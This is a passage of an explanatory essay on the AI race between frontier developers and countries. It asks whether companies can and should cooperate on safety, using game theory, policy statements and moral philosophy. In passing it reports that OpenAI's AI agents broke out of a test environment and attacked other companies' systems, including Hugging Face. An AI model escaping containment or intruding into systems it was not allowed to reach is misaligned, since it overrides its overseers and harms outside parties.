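# The AI Race: Whether Developers Can Cooperate on Safety, and Whether They Should

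## Two questions about the AI race

The AI race is the competition among the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and among the countries where those companies operate. Each fears that slowing down will let a rival get ahead. The leading companies, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement about AI systems that may soon do the research needed to build their own more capable successors. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would let everyone slow down together.

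They made two kinds of claim there. They made a descriptive claim, about what is or will be the case, when they said that companies feel unable to slow down alone. They also made a moral claim, about what people should do, when they said that somebody ought to build a way of slowing down. They addressed the moral claim to a government. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not asking any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

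### Will they, and should they?

Whether AI developers will cooperate to slow down is a separate question from whether they should. Each can be answered yes or no, which gives four positions, and by the autumn of 2026 at least one public figure roughly held each of them.

| | They should | They should not |
|---|---|---|
| **They will, or at least can** | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Four AI subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google |
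| **They will not** | Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to force a pause | David Sacks, a former Trump administration official |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult. Under this approach, which he calls pacing, companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea within nine hours. Amodei argued that companies can do this, which is a weaker claim than that they will.

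Sanders's place is an inference from his push, as Berkowitz described it, to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Such a law makes most sense to someone who does not expect the companies to stop by themselves.

The four subscribers, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, allege that the companies have already agreed to slow down and that the agreement is illegal. They oppose "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability", Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety.

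Sacks objects on different grounds. In an August 2026 post quoted in Fortune (2026), he argued that an AI regulator would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". A month later he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the talk of pacing was a bid for regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves. He fits his cell slightly awkwardly because the dare invited restraint he thinks unwise, but its wording suggests that he did not expect anyone to accept.

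Sacks and the subscribers would both allow a company to slow down alone. The July signatories say competition prevents this, and if they are right, allowing it would make little difference.

"Should" can refer to self-interest or to morality. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that powerful nations ought to hurry towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. One version of this view holds that racing serves the nation's own interest. The other holds that racing is morally right, which requires the further premise that this nation's victory would be much better for the world. Sacks's remark about a handicap is an argument from national interest. The distinction matters in practice because a company or country that sees restraint as being in its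 own interest doesn't have to be persuaded to make a sacrifice.

The answer to a moral question can also change when the facts do, even if a person's values stay the same. Amodei thought calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. By September 2026 he believed an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

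### Three strengths of "unavoidable"

People who call the race unavoidable may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

The weakest version is that no developer will slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI who signed the July statement, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. The idea predates the statement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find versions of it in writing by the investor Marc Andreessen (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) and the economist Tyler Cowen (2026). People who want a slowdown and people who oppose one agree on this point, which is some reason to believe it. But it is also convenient for developers to believe, because it excuses them from acting. There are also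 exceptions, at least small ones. After OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked other companies' systems, Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

A stronger version is that no group of developers can agree to slow down. This does not follow from the weak version. People who would never disarm alone sign disarmament treaties, and Gao himself followed his remark by saying that developers must coordinate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. The economists Fudenberg and Koh used a mathematical model to study whether purely self-interested firms could keep to a safe pace without government intervention. They concluded that it depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety.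 An agreement may fail because each party would gain by breaking it, or because competition law forbids it. A government could remove the legal obstacle without changing the incentive to break the agreement.

The strongest version is that not even governments can make developers slow down. A government can use courts, inspectors and fines on companies in its own territory, but it has much less power over another government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom. But this is hard beyond a sovereign state's borders, and officials who cannot bear to lag behind a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

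*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives the reasons in more detail. No global authority can enforce an agreement, developers can copy and modify a model or train one in secret, and it may be unclear which capabilities are dangerous until someone has built them. These difficulties are serious, but they do not prove that the race is robust. The paper presents that claim as a conjecture and concedes that in formal models the outcome depends on the parameters.

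Control can also be partial. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down by at most their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. On that view, governments can make developers slow down, but only by that much.

An argument that establishes only the weak version lacks most of the support needed for the strong version's conclusion. The July signatories accepted the weak version, but they must have had some hope that the strongest version is false, because otherwise their request to the government would have been pointless.

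Predicting a race can also help to cause one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country that races persuades its opponents that they must race too, and may convince them, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. Writing in July 2025, they thought that no race to AGI was yet under way and that belief in one might become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The events of 2026 make their view that no race had begun look dated, but their warning about self-fulfilling belief applies to companies as much as to countries.

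The two questions are connected by a principle of moral philosophy, "ought implies can", which says that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Showing that developers cannot slow down would therefore refute the claim that they should, but predicting that they will not slow down would not refute it.

Much of what people offer as proof that developers cannot cooperate on safety only shows what they might lose by doing so. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and its technical lead. That gives it a reason, perhaps a strong one, to keep going, but it could still stop. The duty can also pass to someone else, since developers who really could not agree among themselves could still ask a government to bind them all.

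### Two games

All three versions of "unavoidable" rest on the idea of a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The textbook example is fishing fleets that empty a sea. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of how this can happen, and they lead to different expectations about AI.

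In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, each can hold back or race, and each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gains the lead over a rival that holds back and avoids defeat by one that races. So both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Promises alone do not help, because each developer does best by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other will keep its own. Cooperation requires something that changes the rewards, such as a penalty for cheating or, if the developers face each other repeatedly, the prospect that the cheated one will race in return.

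The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare. In an AI race with this structure, each company does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. Two companies that both want to slow down may still race because neither is sure the other will hold back. Good information can therefore be enough to secure cooperation, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would require a penalty. If outside evaluators inside each company could show its rival that it was keeping to the agreed pace, neither company would have a reason to race.

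Public discussion has mostly settled on the first model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. In both games, joint restraint is better than a joint race, and the worst position is to hold back while the other side races. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it were confident that its rivals were holding back, and the pressure "not to unilaterally slow" is no evidence on that point.

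Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that advocates of racing wrongly assume a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing against a restrained rival brings no more than joint restraint would, because a race is dangerous and they doubt its winner would dominate everyone else. That puts the situation at the edge of a stag hunt. They offer this ranking of outcomes as an illustration, and someone who valued the prize more would rank them differently.

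### What developers might cooperate on

So far "cooperate" has meant "slow down". Developers can do a good deal together without slowing down, however, and the forms of cooperation make a rough ladder from cheap to costly:

1. Publishing safety research, which rivals can then adopt without negotiating anything.
2. Sharing information about incidents, including embarrassing ones.
3. Testing each other's models, which means inviting a competitor to look for faults.
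4. Common standards for matters such as risk assessment, audits and internal controls.
5. Agreed limits on the speed at which capabilities grow.
6. A joint halt to the development of more capable models.

The order is approximate, since a strict safety standard might be a bigger sacrifice for a company than a loose speed limit. The large step is from the fourth rung to the fifth. On the first four, a company may lose money, time or reputation, but it can still try to get ahead as fast as the shared rules allow. On the fifth, it gives up some of that freedom, and with it what the companies are competing for.

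Even limited cooperation is useful. Nolan reported that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A routine channel for incident reports might have shortened that delay, and neither company would have had to slow its research to set one up.

Success at one level of cooperation is not evidence that developers can reach the next. In September 2026 six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Fierce rivals can evidently sign common standards. Yet Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and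 police yourselves", and a company can follow those terms without slowing down. Failure at a harder level doesn't rule out easier ones either, since companies could still test each other's models if a joint halt proved impossible.

People's opinions also change from rung to rung. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same passage urged the industry to slow down. This puts him in the top left cell of the table on the fifth rung and in the bottom right, next to Sacks, on the sixth. His company, Anthropic, had sounded more open to the sixth rung in June, when it suggested a globally coordinated agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Amodei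 did allow one exception, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A smaller step can still make a larger one easier. Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its rivals did. The evaluators don't slow development themselves, but companies that had agreed to limit their speed would need a way to check that the others were complying, and Amodei regards evaluators as the main way to check any such promise.

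## The view that racing is unavoidable

People who think that nothing will stop the AI race rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Put together from its main advocates, it runs like this:

1. The prize for being first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is so large that coming second could mean permanent defeat.
2. Outsiders cannot easily see a developer's progress, so anyone who signs an agreement could break it in secret.
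3. There are too many developers for one agreement to bind them all.
4. Investors, employees and governments punish a developer that delays.
5. Restraint by one developer therefore changes who wins, but not whether someone builds superintelligence.

If this view is right, the race will continue no matter what any single participant decides. Few of its advocates defend every step of the argument, and some hate the conclusion.

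### The prize and the temptation to cheat

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), argues that the prize for winning the AI race is enormous. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He suggests that the leader might be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines, and that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI systems began to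 improve themselves quickly.

From this, Aschenbrenner concluded that the hope for an international safety treaty was "fanciful", and people on both sides still quote his argument. He argued that two governments will sign a treaty on superintelligence only if both take the technology very seriously. But governments that take it that seriously will also believe that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. The same belief that leads them to sign therefore gives each a reason to attempt "breakout", the arms-control term for a sudden dash past agreed limits, and to expect the other to attempt it too.

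He wrote that nuclear arms control had gone better because the agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be fragile, because the first country to cheat could overpower everyone else. He expected a ban on superintelligence to be fragile for the same reason.

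The breakout argument depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth, since cheating is less tempting when the prize is smaller. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* lists as the first hidden premise of the case for racing that AI could give one superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work is discussed in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare object that military AI lacks the finish line of a race, and that rivals rapidly copy what the leader knows. Aschenbrenner partly agreed about copying. He warned that security at American companies was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms, or even a finished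 model, so he wanted the government to help secure the companies.

The claim about secrecy has some merit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of a model's abilities are imprecise. Yet Aschenbrenner also expected the largest training clusters to need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, and a country would probably struggle to hide that. A secret programme is a greater danger if developers find ways to reach the same result with much less hardware.

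Aschenbrenner, the best-known pessimist about treaties, still believed that a leader could slow down and that a treaty was possible after the race had been decided. He wanted democracies to build up a lead of about two years so that they could "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he thought it should offer China a share in the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules.

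*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts this plan would work, because it requires China to watch the United States approach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, and then to accept American terms. The plan also requires an American government that cares whether its AI is safe. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the dated forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The claim that any treaty would collapse is also a political forecast, so the same weakness may apply to it.

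### No separate act of firing

Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement, gave a different reason for pessimism in a 2026 post, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces. People who want an international agreement on AI often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Ash replied that "you can build nuclear weapons but not use them", and that peace between nuclear powers depends on this. Each side keeps its missiles in their silos because it knows the other could still retaliate.

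Ash argued that, on the safety movement's own view of AGI, building it and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that "winner takes all, and there is no pause button," because if a rival secretly builds AGI and it works as intended when switched on, the contest is over before the other country can respond.

He thought holding back would make sense only for someone who believed that AGI was much more likely than not to destroy everyone. That threshold assumes that the harm of destruction is not much greater than the benefit of victory. For someone who thinks the harm is nine times the benefit, the same kind of calculation in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a threshold of 10%.

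Ash's comparison identifies a real difference. Nuclear deterrence discourages countries from launching weapons, but if AGI has no equivalent of a launch, an agreement would have to prevent it from being built. Inspection would then matter more than the threat of retaliation. Ash also believed that inspection would fail, but the comparison does not show this, and Ash left the argument for another post.

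### How many developers, and what delay costs them

The number of developers matters because the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were nowhere near the frontier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. As long as the most capable models cost billions of dollars to develop, an agreement could leave out most of the 72. That would change if better algorithms let small groups build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

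The evidence of penalties for delay is strongest for governments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects statements by American politicians of both parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". Politicians who advocate cooperation can face criticism. When Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

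The evidence on investors is more mixed. According to Berkowitz, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He evidently expected public shareholders to be less patient, which supports the pessimists, but he also thought OpenAI could afford to wait for a very large sum of money. The argument is weakest for employees, since more than a thousand of them had signed the July statement.

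Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials might risk losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. In a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes, they recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat by the Soviet Union would be worse than nuclear war. They wrote that when several powers reason this way at once, the result is "global Russian roulette".

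Anthropic has accepted the conclusion about lone restraint, at least in part. According to a summary published by Fudan University, Anthropic argued in its June 2026 report that a single laboratory that stopped would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. The company therefore proposed a pause that would bind well-resourced laboratories in several countries at once. The same premise can thus support a joint pause, if the obstacles to an agreement can be overcome.

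### Those who regret the race and those who welcome it

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay from May 2025, criticizes most discussion for starting from one of two attitudes. Some people say that humanity will probably build AGI despite the risk, and others say that it definitely should. The two groups make similar predictions, which can obscure how much they otherwise disagree.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the race as a trap, as does the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The institute's *Nuclear fallacy* agrees with Ash that the winner of an AGI race would take everything and that deterrence would not prevent such a race. But it advises restructuring the game, because building more chips and bigger models only brings disaster closer. People who see the race as a trap have good reason to look for a way out, and would be glad to be proved wrong.

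Sacks, by contrast, approves of much of the competition. In August 2025, while he was still the White House's AI adviser, he said that rivalry among American companies "brings out the best in everyone" and stops any one of them from becoming dominant, an outcome he called "Orwellian" (Fortune, 2025). He worries that the United States might stop racing. In January 2026 he warned that too much pessimism about AI could make the country lose the race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In June he put the American lead at six to nine months and opposed an AI regulator modelled on the agency that approves medicines (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). A month later the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for coding websites. Sacks called this "concerning", and Axios' *Kimi K3's performance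 bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) said it suited his argument for leaving the companies alone well.

President Trump went further. *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising fears about "things that won't happen". He said in the same remarks, also covered in Stanciuc's (2026) *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, that whoever wins with AI wins. Someone who believes that the dangers are imaginary has no collective action problem to solve. Trump was saying that the United States ought not to slow down, rather than that it was unable to.

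Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that neither significant legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a major incident. That may well be right, partly because the president refuses to slow down. But people in office are choosing not to slow down, and they or their successors could decide otherwise.

The two camps disagree about what the prize is. For Aschenbrenner it was military dominance, and a few months could settle it. Sacks has said that winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and Transformer reports that he would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than push China into making its own. He is describing a contest for customers, which can go on for decades and have several winners. The American government has also allowed Nvidia, under certain conditions, to sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Officials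 who believed that a lead of a few months would decide the fate of the free world would be unlikely to allow such sales. So although Sacks and Aschenbrenner both speak of a race, Sacks's view does not lend much support to the breakout argument.

Wang has both called for winning the race and warned of its dangers. In January 2025, when he was chief executive of the data company Scale AI, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The same year, he, Hendrycks and Schmidt published their warning about Russian roulette.

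### From prediction to permission

Sometimes the claim that the race is unavoidable serves as an excuse. A developer says that AI is coming anyway, so it may as well be the one to build it. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever we do.
2. So our building it makes no difference to whether the world faces the danger.
3. It is not wrong to do something dangerous if the danger would exist anyway.
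4. So we may build it.

The first two steps are factual claims, but the third is a moral premise that evidence about competition can't establish. Someone could accept the first two and still think that taking part is wrong.

A more ambitious version holds that the developer must build superintelligence because otherwise somebody worse will. Andreessen relied on this extra premise, that a rival would be worse, when he wrote that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. The premise gives an American company a reason to stay ahead of a Chinese one, but much less reason to overtake another American company.

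The factual claim that "someone will build it" is also incomplete, because it leaves open when and how carefully. Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, each new competitor may bring the date forward and leave less time for safety work. Amodei's case for pacing depends on this point. A developer that joins the race can therefore affect the danger even if superintelligence would be built without it.

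### Racing without a reason to race

The argument so far relies on the assumption that each participant gains by going fast. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions that assumption in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She distinguishes between what people are doing and what it would be in their interest to do. This lets her question whether companies are in a race even though they say they are racing and are visibly in a hurry.

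She asks the reader to imagine chess champions playing chess as hard as they can in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and any of them who wants a prize is making a mistake. In the same way, many companies may be building AI quickly even though speed is not the best selfish strategy for any of them.

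Her main analogy is to the siege of Troy. Several cities are each hauling a huge wooden horse through their own gates, desperate to finish before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A citizen who learns that the neighbouring cities are hauling horses too cannot conclude that it would be wise to bring in the biggest one.

Grace thinks the mistake matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing serious risks on others to win, and to justify giving up on persuading their rivals to stop. They assume nothing could change the rivals' minds. If the rivals are confused about their own interests, it is worth talking to them.

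The image leaves out that an AI system that escaped human control in one country could harm every other country, whereas a wooden horse full of soldiers ruins only the city that takes it in. A city would then be in danger from its neighbour's horse whether or not it had one. And if the neighbour's horse held treasure, the neighbour might use the wealth to conquer everyone else, which is what Ash fears. These dangers weaken the case for stopping alone but strengthen the case for getting every city to stop, an attempt that Grace complains people abandon too soon. She has shown that companies' hurrying does not settle whether going slowly would be in their interest, but not that it would be. That depends on how likely each outcome is and how much each party cares about it.

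### Who says there is a race

If companies and governments can be wrong about their interests, someone may benefit from keeping them mistaken. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made this case in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric of the AI race. He wrote that the story of an American race with China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he found that almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the story were in the West. Many of them stood to gain from it through investments or lighter regulation.

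A journalist who worked with him on a later study traced the history for Transformer. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill to require safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

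This history makes the promoters' warnings weaker evidence of a race, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Even twenty executives' claims that there is a race are weak evidence if each executive has something to sell and many of them heard it from one another. Still, people can profit from a true belief, and Transformer grants that some of the promoters are sincere. Companies that call for pacing are also suspected of self-interest, as when Sacks accuses them of regulatory capture.

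The more serious charge is that talk of a race helps to bring one about. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to "wake up" to AGI by itself as American spending grew. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that by presenting AI as a matter of national survival, his essay encourages governments to behave in the ways he fears. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, saw a small example in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the American government released an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

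The reaction to Amodei's slowdown proposal in September 2026 fits the same pattern, though a single anecdote is weak evidence. Trump called the proposal a conspiracy that benefited China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). Each side was so sure the other was hostile that it took the proposal for the other's trick.

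A race is real even if predictions of it helped cause it. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that the race to AGI is among American companies, which use the threat from China to justify it. Those companies would keep competing even if everyone stopped talking about China. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, most of the competitors answer to a single government, which could bind them all without a treaty.

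## The view that developers should coordinate anyway

Many people who expect the AI race to continue still think developers ought to coordinate on safety. They reason that anyone who builds a technology that might kill everybody is putting billions of people at risk without asking them. No developer can remove the danger alone, because others are building the same thing, so each has a duty to look for a remedy with the others. In their view, this duty holds even if the effort will probably fail, just as a doctor may not abandon a patient who will probably die.

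### Risk without consent

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) answers people who thought campaigning for slower progress would betray their friends at AI companies. She argues that AI researchers "do not have a moral right to endanger the world", so requiring more caution does not wrong them. Many of those researchers take the danger seriously themselves. Grace surveyed more than 550 of them in the summer of 2022, and she wrote in TIME the next year that nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more.

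The objection to racing can't rest on lack of consent alone, because drivers, airlines and chemical plants also put strangers at risk every day. If every stranger had a veto, nobody could drive. People mostly accept those risks because they are small and nearly everyone gets something in return. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, denied that racing developers offer a similar exchange. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes him as saying that cutting corners on safety is "really just an act of selfishness", because it raises the risk of harm to everyone for a better chance of private gain.

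Greene's description fits rivalry between American companies fairly well. As Grace remarked in TIME, it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it may matter a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. The description fits less well when a developer sincerely believes that superintelligence will cure diseases worldwide. That developer is risking other people's lives for what it believes is those people's benefit, and the remaining objection is that it did not ask them.

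In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, and 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it would be safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized the result by saying that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. His claim goes beyond the result, since someone can dislike unregulated development and still want the United States to win.

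The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a second survey, of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, in which more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. A campaigning organization published both polls, which covered only Americans, a small minority of the people at risk. The polls are still better evidence of what the public wants than any evidence that people have consented to that risk.

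### From Asilomar to a call for prohibition

Calls for developers to cooperate predate ChatGPT by several years. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* came out of a California conference in January 2017. The fifth principle, "Race Avoidance", reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It concerns common standards and does not mention speed. Hassabis and Musk signed the principles, and research leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and, later, California's legislature endorsed them, according to the Future of Life Institute.

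Musk evidently saw no conflict between the principle and his pessimistic remark the same year that AI companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor that raced while they did not would crush them. Susan Craw, an AI professor whom Conn also interviewed, thought that cooperation would be hard to police unless people accepted the principle, which in her view made the principle even more important.

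Five years later, Grace was arguing with people who already feared AI. She complained that they would spend fifteen years on the extremely hard problem of making superintelligence safe, yet dismissed slowing AI down as unrealistic after very little thought. She wanted them to apply the same ambition to both. She also thought they pictured coordination too narrowly, as a world treaty that every party would be tempted to break. She noted that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without a treaty, because people know it is bad for them. If AI is likely enough to kill the people who build it, spreading good information might achieve much of the coordination needed. Grace admitted she had little evidence, but guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories of the danger would produce a decent slowdown.

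In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked them to stop together, saying the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and it asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. Tegmark, who had organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and he blamed a "race to the bottom".

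Grace's essay in TIME appeared about two months after the letter. She compared the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that the ice may break if he sprints, that Bob might sprint, and that he can at least sprint more carefully than Bob. This reasoning can turn a careful person into a danger. The comparison also suggests talking to Bob as a remedy. Grace pointed out that people in such traps can make commitments, check that others keep them, and lobby governments.

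The *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. By 2026 more than 134,000 people had signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon.

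The signatories do not all read the statement the same way. Hardin reports that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told the institute it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The two readings differ little in practice if scientists are decades from agreeing on how to control superintelligence, but they differ a great deal if that agreement is close.

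The view still had many defenders in 2026, some of them inside the companies. By 28 July, 1,134 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of them anonymously, which suggests that holding this view can be awkward at work.

Over these nine years the demand moved from developers to governments. The Asilomar principle addressed the teams building AI. The 2023 letter called on laboratories to act, and on governments to step in if they didn't. Only governments can enact the prohibition that people asked for in 2025. Campaigners seem to have lost faith in voluntary action by companies, but companies still bear responsibility because they can help or hinder a government that tries to act.

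### "If we don't, someone worse will"

The excuse that someone worse would build superintelligence anyway assumes that it is all right to do harm that somebody else would otherwise do. Philosophers examined this assumption in the 1970s when discussing work on chemical weapons.

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects to chemical warfare, but the colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on without him. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

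A utilitarian, who judges an act by its results for everyone, would tell George to accept. His family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams objected that this ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do.

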